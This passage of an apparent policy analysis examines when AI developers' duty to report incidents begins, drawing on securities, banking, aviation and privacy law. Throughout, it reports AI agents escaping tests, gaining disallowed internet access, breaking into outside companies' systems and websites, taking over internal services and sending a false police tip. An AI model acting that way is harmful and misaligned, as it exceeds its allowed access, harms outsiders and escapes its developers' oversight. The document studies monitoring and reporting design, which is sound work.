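The protocol is also mostly about containing agents. Its list of decisions includes notifying affected outsiders but not reporting to regulators, which the governance framework leaves to a separate legal analysis. A developer could pause a test within half an hour and still take two weeks to ask its lawyers whether to report the incident. The company's records would at least show exactly when staff were paged and when they paused the test. The pause doesn't prove that anyone held a reasonable belief, since staff may pause a test because they can't rule a problem out, though a regulator would ask what they learned next.

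In September OpenAI added a voluntary process for disclosing safety incidents to the public, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a suspected incident for review by the safety and alignment teams. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially ones that involve other companies, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

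The process gives researchers an obvious place to send odd findings, which the team in May may not have had. It also helps address a limit of the reporting laws, because much of the behaviour it covers causes no measurable harm. But even in the ordinary case, six business days is longer than 72 hours, and security and legal obligations can delay publication further. A developer would therefore need to run the legal analysis alongside this process.

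OpenAI published six cases when it announced the process. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident dated from October 2025, while OpenAI says in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it had observed the behaviour in all six cases in the previous six months. If both accounts are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the October incident.

### The delays at Anthropic

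Anthropic disclosed several incidents of its own between July and October 2026, and in at least one, the delay was mostly in discovering the incident rather than reporting it. Its model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic did not notice for about two months. The police were told within perhaps two weeks of the discovery.

At OpenAI, by contrast, a team saw disallowed internet access at about the time it happened. OpenAI made its public announcement eight weeks later, a day after it had connected its agents to the breach.

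| | Event | First noticed inside the company | Outsiders told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July | Late September | Early October |
| OpenAI, disallowed internet access | By 26 May | About 26 May | 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public |

If the reporting deadline runs from when a company knows of an incident, OpenAI's weeks of delay might count in full, while Anthropic's two months would not count unless a court asked what a diligent company would have found. The company that noticed a problem sooner therefore faces the greater legal risk. Noticing the problem also gave OpenAI a chance to stop it while its agents were still active, which may justify this result even though it seems unfair to OpenAI.

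Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The company explained in its September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Staff can also wrongly believe that a test is sealed. An engineer who thinks every target is artificial will see logs of a successful break-in as a good result and have no reason to escalate them. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its old tests.

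The incomplete visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October also came from a model that had got out of a test and acted in the real world. Unlike an ordinary server fault, this kind of escape may not set off an alarm at the developer, and the outsider who receives the form or the tip may be the only person who notices a problem.

### When failing to pass the news upward is the violation

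Laws can also regulate how warnings travel inside a company. The SEC enforced such a requirement in its case against First American, a large US title insurer whose staff knew about a security flaw that its senior executives had never heard of.

First American ran an application for sharing documents about property sales. In January 2019 its security staff found a flaw that let people view documents they had no right to see. They didn't fix it within the time company policy required, and New York's financial regulator later alleged that they had misclassified it as low severity. On 24 May a journalist told First American that the flaw exposed more than 800 million document images, some containing Social Security numbers and financial information. The company issued a press statement that evening and sent a notice to the SEC on 28 May. The executives responsible for both didn't know that the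 security staff had found the flaw months earlier.

The SEC charged First American with failing to maintain disclosure controls, the procedures for getting information to the people who decide what to disclose. It did not accuse the company of missing a deadline or lying to investors. First American settled in June 2021 and paid $487,616 without admitting or denying the findings.

This approach avoids most of the difficulties with imputation and collective knowledge. The SEC only had to show that First American had no adequate way of getting a tester's knowledge to its executives. It didn't have to establish what the company knew in January, or whether the tester's knowledge counted as the company's. A regulator could make the same case against an AI developer without proving when any reporting deadline began to run.

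First American settled, so no court ruled on the theory in that case. In 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed a similar claim against the software company SolarWinds. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had rated two incidents too low on its internal scale, so they didn't reach the executives who decided on disclosure. The judge held that the company had a system for escalating incidents and that mistakes in using it didn't show that the system was deficient.

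OpenAI could make the SolarWinds argument about 27 June, when on-call staff investigated an alert and misjudged its importance. The argument would be less convincing for the whole period, because the team in May and the responders in June had both seen the message board, and neither observation reached the leaders who needed it on 5 July. Failing twice to pass on the same fact looks more like a defect in the system than a single misjudged alert does.

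The SEC's rule protects investors, and OpenAI wasn't a public company at the time. The nearest equivalent in AI law is SB 53's requirement that a large frontier developer follow its published safety framework. That requirement can only be as strict as the framework. In its framework, OpenAI promises that staff will escalate and investigate potential incidents "as appropriate", but doesn't specify how soon or to whom. A regulator would therefore find it hard to prove that the staff on call on 27 June had broken that promise.

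## What each kind of trigger encourages companies to do

A reporting deadline can influence how closely a developer chooses to monitor its models, who reviews the alerts and when its lawyers hear about them. There is little direct evidence of how AI developers respond, because SB 53 is less than a year old and reports under it are confidential. Most of the evidence comes from banking, car manufacturing and aviation, where reporting duties are much older.

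### Actual knowledge and not looking

If a deadline starts only when a company knows of an incident, the company can avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents. Businesses have responded to this kind of incentive in patent law. An American company that knowingly infringes a patent may owe triple damages, and in 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that some companies avoided reading their competitors' patents for that reason.

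AI developers hadn't been looking very hard for incidents either, though this may not have been deliberate. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

The same episode also supports the main reply, that developers have other reasons to look. An agent that no one is watching can break into someone's servers, a danger that unread patents don't pose. The developers that searched their records later disclosed incidents that no American law clearly required them to report.

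A company that doesn't look for incidents also risks hearing about one from somebody else. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care. It cites a study estimating that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hears of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

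Expecting the other party to publish can have a similar effect. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research group. Both organisations published full accounts, though no law required them to. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) attributes this to each side's certainty that the other would publish, but accepts that two reports are limited evidence. Google's behaviour is a counterexample. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Google told the public that Gemini had hacked three companies only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked, nearly two months after the event.

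All these checks depend on an outsider noticing something, so they help very little with an incident that stays inside a developer's network. An actual-knowledge trigger is therefore weakest for these internal incidents, to which GovAI and others want to extend reporting.

### Determinations and slow labelling

General Motors is still the best evidence that a company will put off a decision that starts a deadline. OpenAI provided a milder example in 2026. One of its agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system, and Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, without waiting to finish its internal investigation. OpenAI may have had no deadline to avoid, so its delay looks more like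 an ordinary preference for having the full story first, which a determination trigger allows a company to act on.

A determination trigger produces better reports, because someone responsible has thought about the facts, and it leaves a date that is easy to prove. Early filings under the SEC's rule suggest that companies don't always delay their determinations, at least when shareholders might sue them for staying silent. Without that pressure, a determination trigger needs a second limit that the company can't postpone, such as New York's reasonable-belief test.

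### First suspicion and too many reports

American banks generally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction, counted from when they first detect facts that may call for a report. Banks, casinos, money-transfer businesses and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The 19 banks in a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 reports. Law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the median bank's reports.

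The economist Előd Takáts calls this "crying wolf". If a bank faces a large fine for missing a real case and no penalty for a useless report, it will report almost anything, and investigators then struggle to find the reports that matter. Britain's data-protection regulator had a related problem in 2018, just after the GDPR took effect, when its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to its staff that they had nothing to report. The GDPR's reporting duty requires reasonable certainty of a breach, so over-reporting isn't confined to suspicion triggers.

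AI companies share the worry. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, asks for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors" in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Duplicate reports add to the burden. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a cyber incident at a single utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions.

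The banks' 4% figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators also search old reports when a name comes up in a new case. There are also thousands of banks and only a handful of frontier developers, though a single developer can generate a lot of material. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for.

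### Any employee's knowledge and the written record

When any employee's knowledge of an incident can start the reporting period, a company has a strong reason to get that information quickly to the staff who handle reporting. Drug companies work under such a rule, and they commonly tell all staff, including sales representatives, to pass on any report of a side effect within one working day.

The same rule can make employees nervous about writing things down, since a message saying "I think the agent hurt someone" would set the date the duty to report began. In training slides from 2008, GM told engineers to avoid dozens of words in their documents, including "defect", and to write that a part "does not perform to design". GM was mainly worried about lawsuits, and its reporting deadline didn't depend on what any employee knew, so the example shows that companies will discourage candid writing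 but not that a deeming provision makes them do it. A developer could also respond to the rule by letting fewer people see the logs, which would be worse for safety than vague wording.

Keeping no written record doesn't delay the reporting deadline, and it can hurt the company. A developer that says it learned of an incident on 12 March will want a record showing that its staff had good reason to close an alert about it on 5 March.

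### An invented year of alerts

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's monitors raise 2,000 alerts in a year, 20 of which concern reportable events. Each review passes 90% of the reportable cases and 5% of the rest, independently of any other review.

| Developer reports | Reports | Real | False | Real cases missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every alert | 2,000 | 20 | 1,980 | 0 |
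| After one review | 117 | 18 | 99 | 2 |
| After two reviews | About 21 | About 16 | About 5 | About 4 |

The first review passes 18 real cases (20 × 0.9) and 99 false ones (1,980 × 0.05). The second passes 16.2 real cases (18 × 0.9) and 4.95 false ones (99 × 0.05). The share of reports that are real rises from 1% to 15% after the first review and to 77% after the second.

The second review therefore removes about 94 false reports and loses 1.8 real ones. If an official needs an hour to deal with each false report, the review saves the authority about two and a half weeks of one person's work. That is a small saving in exchange for never hearing about roughly two incidents in which someone may have been hurt. The review is easier to justify if each report sends investigators to the company, or if the missed cases are minor.

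The second review also takes time. Suppose the first review takes one day and the second takes two more, because it needs a senior engineer who can read the agent's full logs. A 72-hour clock that starts with the alert runs out just as the second review ends, before anyone has written the report. A 15-day clock leaves 12 days to write it. An agent can do a great deal in two days, and under either clock the authority hears about all 16 surviving cases two days later than it could have.

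The figures for two reviews are also optimistic because real reviews are rarely independent. A false alarm that passed the first review probably looks alarming to the second reviewer too, who may also have read the first reviewer's notes. If the second review passed half of the 99 false alarms, the developer would send about 66 reports, only a quarter of which would concern real incidents. Two AI reviewers built on the same underlying model might make the same mistakes, in which case the second review would add little besides delay.

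A developer could recover some of the missed cases by checking a sample of closed alerts. The second review closes about 96 alerts, and about 1.8 of them are real. Checking 96 of the 1,883 alerts closed at the first review would find 0.1 real cases on average. An audit should therefore start with the alerts closed at the second review, where the two reviewers disagreed.

Penalties also affect the number of reports. Suppose that preparing a report costs the developer $5,000, the penalty for failing to report a real incident is $1 million, and the authority catches one failure in ten. The expected penalty for not reporting an unreviewed alert is 1% × 10% × $1 million, or $1,000, so the developer won't report it. If the penalty is $10 million, the maximum in an earlier version of SB 53, the expected penalty is $10,000, and the developer will report all 2,000 alerts unless it has time to review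 them first. Flooding is therefore most likely when a law combines a high penalty with a deadline too short for even one review.

### Short first reports

Regulators can keep the speed of early reporting by accepting a brief notice first and the details later. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports, and under the EU Code of Practice developers are expected to update theirs. In the example, the developer would send 117 short notices after the first review. Two days later it would confirm about 21 and withdraw the other 96.

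If an official spends 15 minutes on each notice, this developer's notices would take about 29 hours a year. Notices from ten such developers would take 290 hours, which one official could manage. If the same ten sent a notice for every alert, the work would take 5,000 hours. The authority would also keep the withdrawn notices, including the two about real incidents, and could match one to a victim's complaint months later.

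A well-designed form reduces the work further. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has revised its cyber-incident form to cut duplicate questions and help analysts prioritise reports and spot attacks that might be linked, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). It did so before reporting became compulsory, as its mandatory rule was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

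To file early, companies must trust the authority not to punish them for a first notice with few details. Fischer and Presta report that the European AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. The decision may have had nothing to do with how early OpenAI filed, but other developers could easily conclude that it is safer to wait until they have more to say. A regulator could prevent this by stating the minimum a first notice must contain.

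### Near misses and protection for candour

GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, including near misses. It would also require developers to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up checks and lessons shared across the industry. Finally, it recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to the developer that runs it. This last change could affect reporting deadlines most directly. If the clinic could have seen whose agent was in its systems, it might have complained on 2 March instead of a week later.

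Regulators could learn about weaknesses from near-miss reports before anyone was hurt, and a trigger based on near misses would depend much less on news of an injury. But there are many more near misses than incidents, so applying a 72-hour clock to each would again flood the regulator with reports. Monthly batches would probably work as well, since near misses don't require an emergency response.

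Penalties also discourage companies from reporting near misses. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting for learning from reporting for accountability and found that few systems do both, because someone who fears a fine won't volunteer a mistake. They suggest separate systems. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, similarly propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, would tie each cyber-reporting duty to a public purpose, and the same approach would suit AI. An emergency service needs a report as soon as an incident is suspected, while a researcher studying why agents escape can wait for the full investigation.

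Aviation is an example of how protecting people who report their own mistakes can work. The FAA set up a confidential safety reporting scheme in 1975 but soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty, though not after an accident or a crime. The pilot must report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have. Pilots therefore have a reason to report early, since they get no protection if they wait until they are about to be found out.

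Leniency can also get companies to submit overdue reports. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies reduced and capped penalties if they searched their files for serious risks they should have reported, and they handed over more than 10,000 studies. The companies had neglected a duty to report information that "reasonably supports" the conclusion that a chemical is dangerous. That trigger is much like New York's, so good wording hadn't been enough to get the reports filed.

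GovAI recommends piloting a safe harbour, which would legally protect developers that report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, combines liability protection with something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages for taking part in good faith. The White House task force's advice of November 2026 is cruder. According to Emergent, it asks federal agencies to limit liability for 12 months, on the ground that existing enforcement standards may discourage information sharing.

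A safe harbour should protect the report but leave the underlying conduct open to punishment. Otherwise, critics could object that a company can escape punishment for recklessness by reporting promptly. Congress took this approach in CIRCIA, the federal cyber-incident law. A report made under it can't be used as evidence in court, but a regulator can still prove the same facts from the company's logs. A developer would gain less from this protection than from full immunity, but it would lose nothing by reporting promptly.

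### Sending the first review through lawyers

Developers that worry their records could be used against them may prefer to have lawyers run the first review. Legal privilege generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if their purpose was to obtain legal advice. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. A regulator can't demand an engineer's message asking counsel whether the law requires a report, but it can ask the engineer what the logs showed.

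Companies often try to extend the protection further. After hackers stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired a security firm, Mandiant, to investigate, and the bank refused to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. A federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for the same kind of work, would have needed a similar report anyway, and had shared this one with about 50 employees and four regulators.

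That ruling encourages a company either to separate its legal investigation from its technical one or to put less in writing. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who handle data breaches and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from producing written reports, partly to protect privilege. The researchers thought this made it harder for companies to learn from breaches. An AI developer that worked the same way might lack the account of an agent's behaviour that it needs to prevent another incident.

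Early legal review can save time, because a lawyer can recognise a reportable event that an engineer sees as merely odd. In the clinic example, counsel needed four days after the incident lead connected the evidence, while a lawyer on the response team from 12 March might have needed one day. But if staff can't investigate until counsel replies, a busy legal department delays the investigation.

Sending the matter to lawyers doesn't stop the clock, because lawyers are also the company's agents. What they learn in their work normally counts as the company's knowledge, even if their advice stays confidential. In the *Twitter* decision, the date the regulator used against the company was when its legal team recognised a potential breach.

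Privilege is also narrower in Europe. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege doesn't protect communications with in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so privilege may not protect a developer's emails with its in-house lawyers from the AI Office either.

### Required records and deeming provisions

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the American state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify this. Doing so is probably the best way to address companies' fear of writing things down, because a company can't easily discourage record-keeping that the law requires.

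Only a few records are useful for a reporting deadline: when an alert arrived, who opened it and when, what that person decided, and why. Software can log everything except the reason, so those records don't depend on anyone's willingness to write a frank message. Requiring companies to keep every agent's full activity for years would be much more expensive, and the resulting archive would count against them under some theories of corporate knowledge. Lawmakers could reduce that concern by stating that storing a log doesn't by itself start the reporting clock.

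A deeming provision would settle most disputes over whose knowledge counts. It works best alongside required records, because by itself it gives staff more reason to keep quiet. It would also be fairer if it allowed a fixed time for information to move through the company, as the consumer-product rules do with five working days. Five days is too long for a law that requires a report within three, but one day might be about right for a complaint that mentions an injury.

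### The federal incident-readiness practices

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The practices cover five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The reporting stage consists of coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

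Several of the practices would counter the incentives that triggers create:

- **Severity criteria.** Developers should set indicators and severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance. This makes slow labelling harder, because staff apply a standard that existed before anyone knew how inconvenient the answer would be.
- **Testing the monitors.** Developers should validate their monitoring. Without that, nobody would know whether a review passes 90% of real cases or 40%.
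- **Inbound channels.** Developers should create ways for outsiders to report incidents, which would have given the clinic a better route than customer support.
- **Drills.** Staff should rehearse detection, response and reporting. A drill would show a developer whether a warning can get from an engineer to a lawyer within 72 hours before it has to find out for real.

The agencies also advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the company's security. A developer that followed this advice would have trouble dismissing signs of an escape as a harmless test result.

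This guidance is voluntary, so a developer that prefers not to look for incidents can ignore the chapter on how to find them. The agencies also left a common severity scale for future work, so each company still writes its own. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, also lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas that need more work. Even so, a court could use voluntary practices as evidence of what a careful developer does. If most large developers adopt them, the ones that don't may find it harder to argue that they could not have known about an incident sooner.

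### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, a month after announcing its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

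A duty to monitor for incidents directly addresses a developer's incentive not to look for them. The reporting duty could still begin at discovery, because a developer that avoided discovering an incident by not monitoring would already be breaking the law. This is a better remedy than asking a court to guess when a developer that never looked would have found the incident.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is much narrower than GovAI's. It covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" might include some near misses. But the definition might not cover an agent that took over one of OpenAI's own internal services, as agents did before the breach, or one that sent the police a false tip. The narrow definition would keep the number of reports down but exclude many of the early warnings that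 a regulator would most want.

The request could also help OpenAI against its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites chief executive Darren Kimura, who said that large companies may already have the systems and money to absorb the cost, while their rivals may not. OpenAI has described its own new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". The concern about competition has some force because SB 53's reporting duty applies to frontier developers of every size. It supports scaling the monitoring requirement to a developer's revenue, as SB 53 already does with safety frameworks, but is a weak reason to let small developers run dangerous agents without monitoring.
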